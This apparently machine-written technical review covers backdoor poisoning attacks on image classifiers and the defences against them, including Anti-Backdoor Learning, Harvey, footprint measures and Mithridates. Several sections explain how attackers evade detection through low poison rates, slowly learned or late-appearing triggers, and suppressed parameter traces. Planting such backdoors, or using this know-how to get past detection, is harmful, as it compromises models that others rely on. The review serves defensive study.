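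In a clean-label attack, the poisoned pictures match their labels, so the reviewer can look only for the trigger and any other changes the attacker made to help the network learn it. Turner and colleagues' attack worked with 300 poisoned pictures of dogs, or 0.6% of the dataset, so a sample of 500 would contain three of them on average. To have an even chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would need about a 23% chance of recognizing each poisoned picture they looked at. Turner and colleagues kept their perturbation small enough that every picture they inspected still matched its label. The perturbation could still be noticeable, since a picture can look odd and plainly show a dog.

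Hiding the trigger while leaving the labels correct makes a backdoor attack less successful. When Xiang and colleagues tuned six older attacks to be invisible and left the labels correct, the attacks' average success rates on the enlarged datasets ranged from 2% to 18%. Xiang and colleagues' own attack averaged 72% with a fifth of the target class poisoned, ranging from 98% on a small version of CIFAR-10 to 40% on a dataset with 196 types of car. Their attack therefore weakens the trade-off but doesn't remove it on every dataset.

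### Triggers that appear only in use

Some attackers change only the labels, so the training pictures contain no trigger for a reviewer to see. The attacker adds the trigger to a picture only when using the finished model. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) introduced one such attack, FLIP, which a dishonest crowd worker who labels pictures could carry out. FLIP searches for wrong labels that make a network trained on clean pictures develop much like one trained on pictures with a trigger.

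A reviewer can still check the labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) examined a FLIP attack meant to make a model classify trucks as deer. Of the 1,500 changed labels, 1,297 were on pictures of trucks and 1,209 were changed to "deer". The study warns against defences that assume all the poison is in one class or has one label, but a reviewer who tallied the errors would see that far too many involved trucks and deer.

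Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, needed far fewer wrong labels. They trained a generative network to find a feature already present in some ordinary pictures, such as a certain background colour, and gave the target label to the pictures that showed it most clearly. To attack the finished model, they used the same network to add the feature to new pictures. The "stealth" in their title mainly means preserving accuracy on clean pictures, which fell by less than one percentage point.

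On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues reached 98.5% attack success by changing 45 labels, or 0.1% of those outside the target class. The same rate gave 45.9% on CIFAR-100. A reviewer who checked 500 random CIFAR-10 pictures and noticed half of the wrong labels would have only about a 20% chance of finding one. An automated tool for finding label errors did not single out the poisoned pictures either. Xu and colleagues recommend having several parties label and audit the data, which would at least stop one dishonest annotator from deciding a label alone.

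Other attackers use a weaker trigger in the training pictures than in the pictures they later give the deployed model. Tajalli and colleagues point out that Adap-Patch and Narcissus both do this. Measuring the stronger trigger therefore makes these attacks look easier to find in the training data than they are. A reviewer would have a better chance of seeing the trigger in the model's inputs after deployment.

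A customer who receives a finished model, as with WaNet, BppAttack and LIRA, may have only those inputs to inspect. The customer would see a triggered picture only when the attacker used one, perhaps just once. The chance of noticing it would then be d, and the customer would have no other triggered pictures to check if the trigger was too faint to notice in that one.

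## Detecting backdoors by how they are learned and the traces they leave

A defender who cannot see a trigger can still watch how the network learns it. Li, Koren and colleagues found from loss curves that networks fit poisoned pictures faster than clean ones, and they argue that this puts the attacker in a dilemma. A trigger that is easy to learn makes the loss on the poisoned pictures drop abruptly in the first few epochs, which a defender can look for, while a trigger that is learned slowly works badly or needs a much higher poison rate. They conclude that stronger attacks are easier to detect. If so, making a trigger fainter would be little help to the attacker, because the defender can detect the attack without seeing the trigger.

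### Anti-Backdoor Learning step by step

Li, Koren and colleagues give two reasons why training for a few epochs and then discarding the pictures with the lowest loss fails as a defence. First, some poisoned pictures keep a high loss, and certain attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned pictures. Second, many clean pictures also have a low loss by about the 20th epoch. With the patch on 10% of CIFAR-10, only 26% of the pictures they isolated this way were poisoned.

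Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), therefore changes the training itself:

1. For the first 20 epochs, hold each picture's loss near a threshold γ = 0.5 by replacing the loss ℓ with sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ. Above the threshold, training lowers the loss as usual. Below it, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up.
2. Rank all the pictures by loss and isolate the lowest 1%.
3. Train normally on the whole dataset for 60 epochs to recover accuracy.
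4. For the last 20 epochs, minimise the average loss on the remaining pictures minus the average loss on the isolated ones.

A loss of 0.5 means the network gives the picture's label a probability of e^(−0.5), or about 61%. The first step keeps the loss on clean pictures from settling far below 0.5, but the loss on poisoned pictures falls so fast that it drops below 0.5 anyway. In the test with the patch, all of the isolated pictures were poisoned.

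The minus sign in the last step makes the network unlearn the isolated pictures. Unlearning matters because most of the poisoned pictures are still in the dataset. At a poison rate of 10%, CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 poisoned pictures, and ABL isolates at most 500 of them. When Li, Koren and colleagues deleted the isolated pictures and retrained from scratch, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Unlearning them instead cut the success rate to 3%. All the poisoned pictures share a trigger and a target label, so breaking the link between the two on 500 pictures also breaks it for the rest.

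The table compares three attacks that the network learned quickly with the three it learned more slowly, all at a 10% poison rate on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Fall in poisoned loss | Success without defence | Success after ABL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | Fast | 100% | 3.0% |
| Blend | Fast | 100% | 16.2% |
| Dynamic (sample-specific) | Fast | 100% | 18.5% |
| SIG (wave pattern) | Slower | 99.5% | 0.1% |
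| FC | Slower | 88.5% | 0.1% |
| LBA | Slower | 99.1% | 0.1% |

ABL worked better against the attacks that the network learned more slowly, the opposite of what the dilemma predicts. The network still learned even these attacks faster than the clean pictures, and ABL needs that difference. Li, Koren and colleagues suspect that the blend is harder to isolate because it looks like a natural artefact, and clean pictures can contain similar patterns.

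ABL reduced the average success rate of the ten attacks tested on CIFAR-10 from 97.7% to 7.7%. Benign accuracy averaged 84.8%, about a point higher than without the defence. ABL remained effective at a 50% poison rate, where the patch attack succeeded 5.0% of the time and the blend attack 27.3%. The lowest poison rate tested was 1%.

### Backdoors that the network does not learn first

Many successful attacks use less poison than that. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested ABL on CIFAR-10 at poison rates of 5% and 0.3% in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. They used a patch attack, a clean-label attack with a high-frequency pattern, and Adap-Blend, which blends its trigger into the picture and, like Adap-Patch, leaves the correct labels on some triggered training pictures.

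| Attack | Poison rate | Success without defence | Poisoned pictures that ABL isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5% | 100% | 95% |
| Patch | 0.3% | 99% | 2% |
| High-frequency pattern | 5% | 99% | 93% |
| High-frequency pattern | 0.3% | 70% | 1% |
| Adap-Blend | 5% | 82% | 0% |
| Adap-Blend | 0.3% | 51% | 0% |

In this test, ABL isolated 5% of the dataset, or 2,500 pictures. At a 0.3% poison rate, it found about three of the 150 patched pictures, fewer than the seven or eight expected from picking 2,500 at random. The network evidently learned most clean pictures before it learned the patched ones.

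Guo and colleagues describe ABL's first stage as ten epochs of training followed by a ranking, without mentioning the threshold on the losses. They may therefore have tested a weaker version, which would explain part of the gap between their results at 0.3% and the good results of Li, Koren and colleagues at 1%. A weaker version is less likely to explain why ABL missed Adap-Blend completely at both rates, because that attack's conflicting labels keep the losses on poisoned examples high.

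Attackers can also slow the learning by making the backdoor more complicated. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used one white square to send pictures to several target classes, depending on what each picture showed. The network then has to recognise the picture as well as the square, so the backdoor is no longer clearly easier to learn than the ordinary task, and ABL became ineffective. But at low poison rates, adding target classes makes the attack less successful. With 0.2% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, success was 87.8% with one target class, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. Choosing the target classes carefully recovered an average of 6.7 points on that dataset. This attack does fit the dilemma, since the backdoor that ABL missed also needed more poison.

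In other cases, the clean data are easier to learn than usual. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tested ABL on classifiers built on pre-trained encoders, networks that have already learned general visual features. In one setting, the model learned patched and clean pictures at about the same pace and learned blended pictures more slowly than clean ones. This is probably because a good encoder leaves so little to learn about the ordinary classes that the model no longer learns the trigger faster. The problem also affects malware detectors. Against the clean-label attack in *RAMP* (2026), ABL isolated none of 320 poisoned files for one model and eight for another.

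### Whether a trigger can escape both sides

Poisoning 0.3% of the training pictures with the patch is already enough for the attack to succeed without being detected. With 150 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, and ABL missed nearly all of those pictures.

This is possible because a network can learn a trigger from few examples without learning it in few epochs, which the dilemma does not account for. Li, Koren and colleagues plotted the loss for the patch at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and it fell faster at higher rates. An attacker whose trigger works with few poisoned pictures can therefore poison less data and also slow the learning. If a faint trigger needs a 5% poison rate, the network may well learn it early enough for ABL to catch it.

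People can see the patch, but the high-frequency pattern comes closer to escaping detection entirely. On Imagenette at a 0.3% poison rate (about 28 pictures), the attack succeeded 93% of the time, even though every poisoned picture had its correct label, and ABL isolated none of those pictures. Guo and colleagues do not report how visible the pattern is, so it may not count as hidden.

Newer defences are designed to work even when the poisoned pictures do not have the lowest losses from the start. Guo and colleagues combine two checks, assuming that the defender has ten verified clean pictures per class. The first compares each training picture's label with the partly trained model's prediction. This catches poison that the network learns late, because the model still classifies the picture by what it shows. The second flags pictures whose internal features lie far from those of the verified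 pictures with the same label, and makes the model unlearn them. On CIFAR-10, the second check alone found 99% of the patched pictures at a 0.3% poison rate. With both checks, attack success stayed below 2% for all three attacks at both rates.

Zhao and Wressnegger go the other way in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* and train a model to be as thoroughly backdoored as possible. Their method, Harvey, keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss. If 10% of the dataset is poisoned and all of it lands in that half, the poison rate there doubles to 20%. Harvey trains a new model on the low-loss pictures, makes it unlearn the others, and repeats the process until the model responds to little except the trigger. It can then treat any picture whose label this model finds likely as suspect. The loss it uses is

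C × (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the picture's label and C is a constant. The cut-off of C/2 therefore corresponds to a probability of 50%. An earlier model in the sequence rescues clean pictures of the target class, which the final model also tends to recognise. Harvey brought attack success below 2% in the worst case, but the dirty-label tests all used a 10% poison rate. With very little poison, the first low-loss half might not contain most of it.

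A higher poison rate does not always help the defender. *BackdoorBench* compared defences at five poison rates from 0.1% to 10%. Most defences that filter out suspicious pictures let more attacks through as the rate rose, probably because they missed more poisoned pictures. With fine-tuning on clean data, attack success rose at first and then fell sharply at the highest rates. For one clean-label attack, the model before fine-tuning classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning pictures correctly at a 5% poison rate but only 92% at 10%. Fine-tuning therefore had more to correct in the second model and changed its neurons more.

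### Footprints inside the model

The feature check found patched pictures that the loss ranking had missed, so a backdoor can leave traces in a model even when its learning speed doesn't reveal it. Tajalli and colleagues call such measurable differences footprints and look for them in three "spaces": the input, the model's internal features, and its parameters.

Feature footprints are measured in the layer just before the output, where a ResNet18 represents each picture as 512 numbers. The footprint is large if the triggered pictures form their own group there. One measure of this, the silhouette score, compares how close each picture is to its own group with how close it is to the other. A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

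A backdoor's parameter footprint is the trace it leaves in the network's channels, each of which detects one kind of pattern. The channel Lipschitz bound (UCLC) is an upper limit on how strongly a channel can amplify a change in its input, and a defender can compute it from the weights alone. Trigger-activated change (TAC) measures how much adding the trigger changes a channel's output. If a backdoor depends on a few very sensitive channels, those channels score high on both measures.

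Tajalli and colleagues ranked ten attacks on each measure within each dataset and averaged the ranks, so that 0 stands for the smallest footprint and 1 for the largest:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Input | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack quantisation | Training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DFBA (patch) | Finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| WaNet warp | Training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
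| BadNets patch | Data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Grond | Training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Adap-Patch | Data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Blend | Data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Adap-Blend | Data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| DFST (style filter) | Training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus | Data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

BppAttack has the smallest input footprint, Adap-Patch the smallest feature footprint and Grond the smallest parameter footprint. Adap-Patch and Grond do best in the spaces their designers targeted. Grond reduces its parameter footprint by weakening overly sensitive channels during training. DFBA, by contrast, plants its backdoor by editing a single channel in each layer of a finished model, which makes that channel stand out.

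Tajalli and colleagues calculated rank correlations over 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poison rate to see whether attacks with a small footprint on one measure also have small footprints on others. A correlation of 1 means the attacks rank in the same order on both measures, −1 means the opposite order, and 0 means no relation. Within datasets, input footprints correlated at −0.09 with feature footprints and at −0.28 with parameter footprints. Feature and parameter footprints correlated at +0.42.

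The size of the change to the picture is therefore almost unrelated to the traces in the features, but smaller changes are weakly associated with larger traces in the parameters. This association is uncertain because the 76 combinations come from only ten attacks. When Tajalli and colleagues resampled whole attacks, the correlation between input and parameter footprints across all datasets combined was −0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.41 to 0.07.

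### Failed backdoors and what the correlations can prove

A backdoor can have a small footprint because the network never learned it. A model that ignores the trigger processes triggered pictures much like clean ones. On Imagenette, BppAttack's trigger-activated change was 0.39 at a 0.3% poison rate, where the attack failed, and 59.2 at 5%, where it mostly worked. The failed attack would therefore seem stealthier if judged by footprint alone.

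Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the weak attacks. Requiring at least 60% success removed 15 of the 76 combinations, and requiring 80% removed 25. The same three attacks still each had the smallest footprint in its own space. With the 60% filter, the overall correlation between input and parameter footprints strengthened from −0.24 to −0.32, so failed backdoors do not explain the negative correlation.

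The stricter filter left only one combination each for Adap-Patch and Grond. Tajalli and colleagues retrained each one 14 more times on CIFAR-10. In every run, Adap-Patch had a lower silhouette score than any of 28 models with the patch, the blend, WaNet or BppAttack, and Grond had a lower Lipschitz bound than any of them. But attacks with small internal footprints tended to succeed less often. Adap-Patch on Tiny-ImageNet had the smallest feature footprint and succeeded only 41.6% of the time.

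These results don't prove that hiding a trigger causes larger traces inside the model, because the attacks differ in much more than visibility. WaNet and BppAttack interfere with training, and Grond deliberately suppresses the traces that the parameter measures detect. The plain patch also fits a causal explanation poorly, since it is easy to see but leaves internal traces about as large as BppAttack's, although two failed models lower BppAttack's averages. A better experiment would train models on the same trigger at several strengths, choose poison rates that give equal attack success, and compare the traces.

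Some of the relation may also come from how one of the measures works. The strongest link between spaces was a negative one between the total change to the picture and a score called TUP, which for each channel is

(trigger's effect in the backdoored model / trigger's effect in a clean model) × Lipschitz bound

Suppose a backdoor has to change a channel's output by 10 to flip the prediction. If a visible trigger already changes it by 5 in a clean model, the ratio of the backdoored change to the clean change is 2. If a faint trigger changes it by only 1, the ratio is 10. The network does have to amplify the faint trigger more, but the ratio is higher even though the final change in the backdoored model is 10 in both cases.

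### Which defences found which footprints

Tajalli and colleagues checked the measurements against ten existing defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. They first adjusted for the dataset and for how well each attack had worked before the defence. The outcomes then followed the way each defence works:

| What the defence does | Examples | Footprint most closely associated with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
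| Reconstructs a possible trigger | Neural Cleanse, TABOR, BAN | Input |
| Looks for unusual pictures or features | SPECTRE, Spectral Signatures | Features |
| Removes or repairs suspicious parts of the model | CLP, I-BAU | Parameters |

CLP, for example, needs no data and removes the channels with the highest Lipschitz bounds, so an attack like Grond that keeps those bounds low is more likely to survive it. No measure predicted the outcome for every defence. So even an invisible trigger can fail against a defence that inspects the model, and an attack that defeats one kind of defence may fail against another.

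A defender also may not be able to find the footprint a backdoor leaves. Of the study's measures, only the Lipschitz bound can be computed from the model's weights alone. The others require clean data and either the trigger or the list of poisoned pictures, which a real defender would not have.

### Raising the attacker's costs

In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found training settings that make attackers use more poisoned data, though these settings do not detect backdoors. Engineers already search for settings that give high accuracy, so the method adds resistance to backdoors as a second goal of that search and leaves the rest of the training unchanged.

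The search begins by finding accurate settings and measuring the resistance point of the deliberately easy backdoor. It then poisons the training data at twice that rate and tries hundreds of other settings. One way to combine the two goals is to maximise

a × (benign accuracy) − (1 − a) × (success of the easy backdoor)

The weight a depends on how much accuracy the engineer will give up to weaken the backdoor. Someone who would give up 3 points of accuracy to cut the backdoor's success by 100 points should use a = 100/103, or about 0.97. A model with 89% accuracy and a fully working backdoor then scores about 83.5, the same as one with 86% accuracy and no backdoor. Finally, the engineer measures the resistance point again under the new settings.

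| Dataset | Resistance point before | After | Increase | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006% | 0.032% | 5.3 times | 2.8 |
| CelebA | 0.031% | 0.121% | 3.9 times | 1.4 |
| RTE | 0.402% | 1.566% | 3.9 times | 1.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.035% | 0.120% | 3.4 times | 2.2 |
| ImageNet | 0.004% | 0.010% | 2.5 times | 3.3 |

The realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10 also needed more poisoned pictures under the new settings. A larger increase in the number needed, roughly tenfold, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 15 points. Under those settings, the easy backdoor still needed only about 28 poisoned pictures, while the single-pixel trigger needed about 890.

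Whether this stops an attacker depends on how hard it is to plant each extra picture. Someone who can upload three pictures to an open website can probably upload 16. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov have in mind datasets with many contributors, where moderation and limits per person make the attacker's effort roughly proportional to the amount of poison. In federated learning, where users train a shared model on their own devices, their search raised the share of users the attacker must control from 4% to 9% on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

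Making a network more resistant to backdoors can also make it less accurate on people or things that appear rarely in the training data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut CIFAR-10's cat class to 500 pictures and found that the resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats. Those settings slow learning from small numbers of unusual pictures, whether or not they are poisoned.
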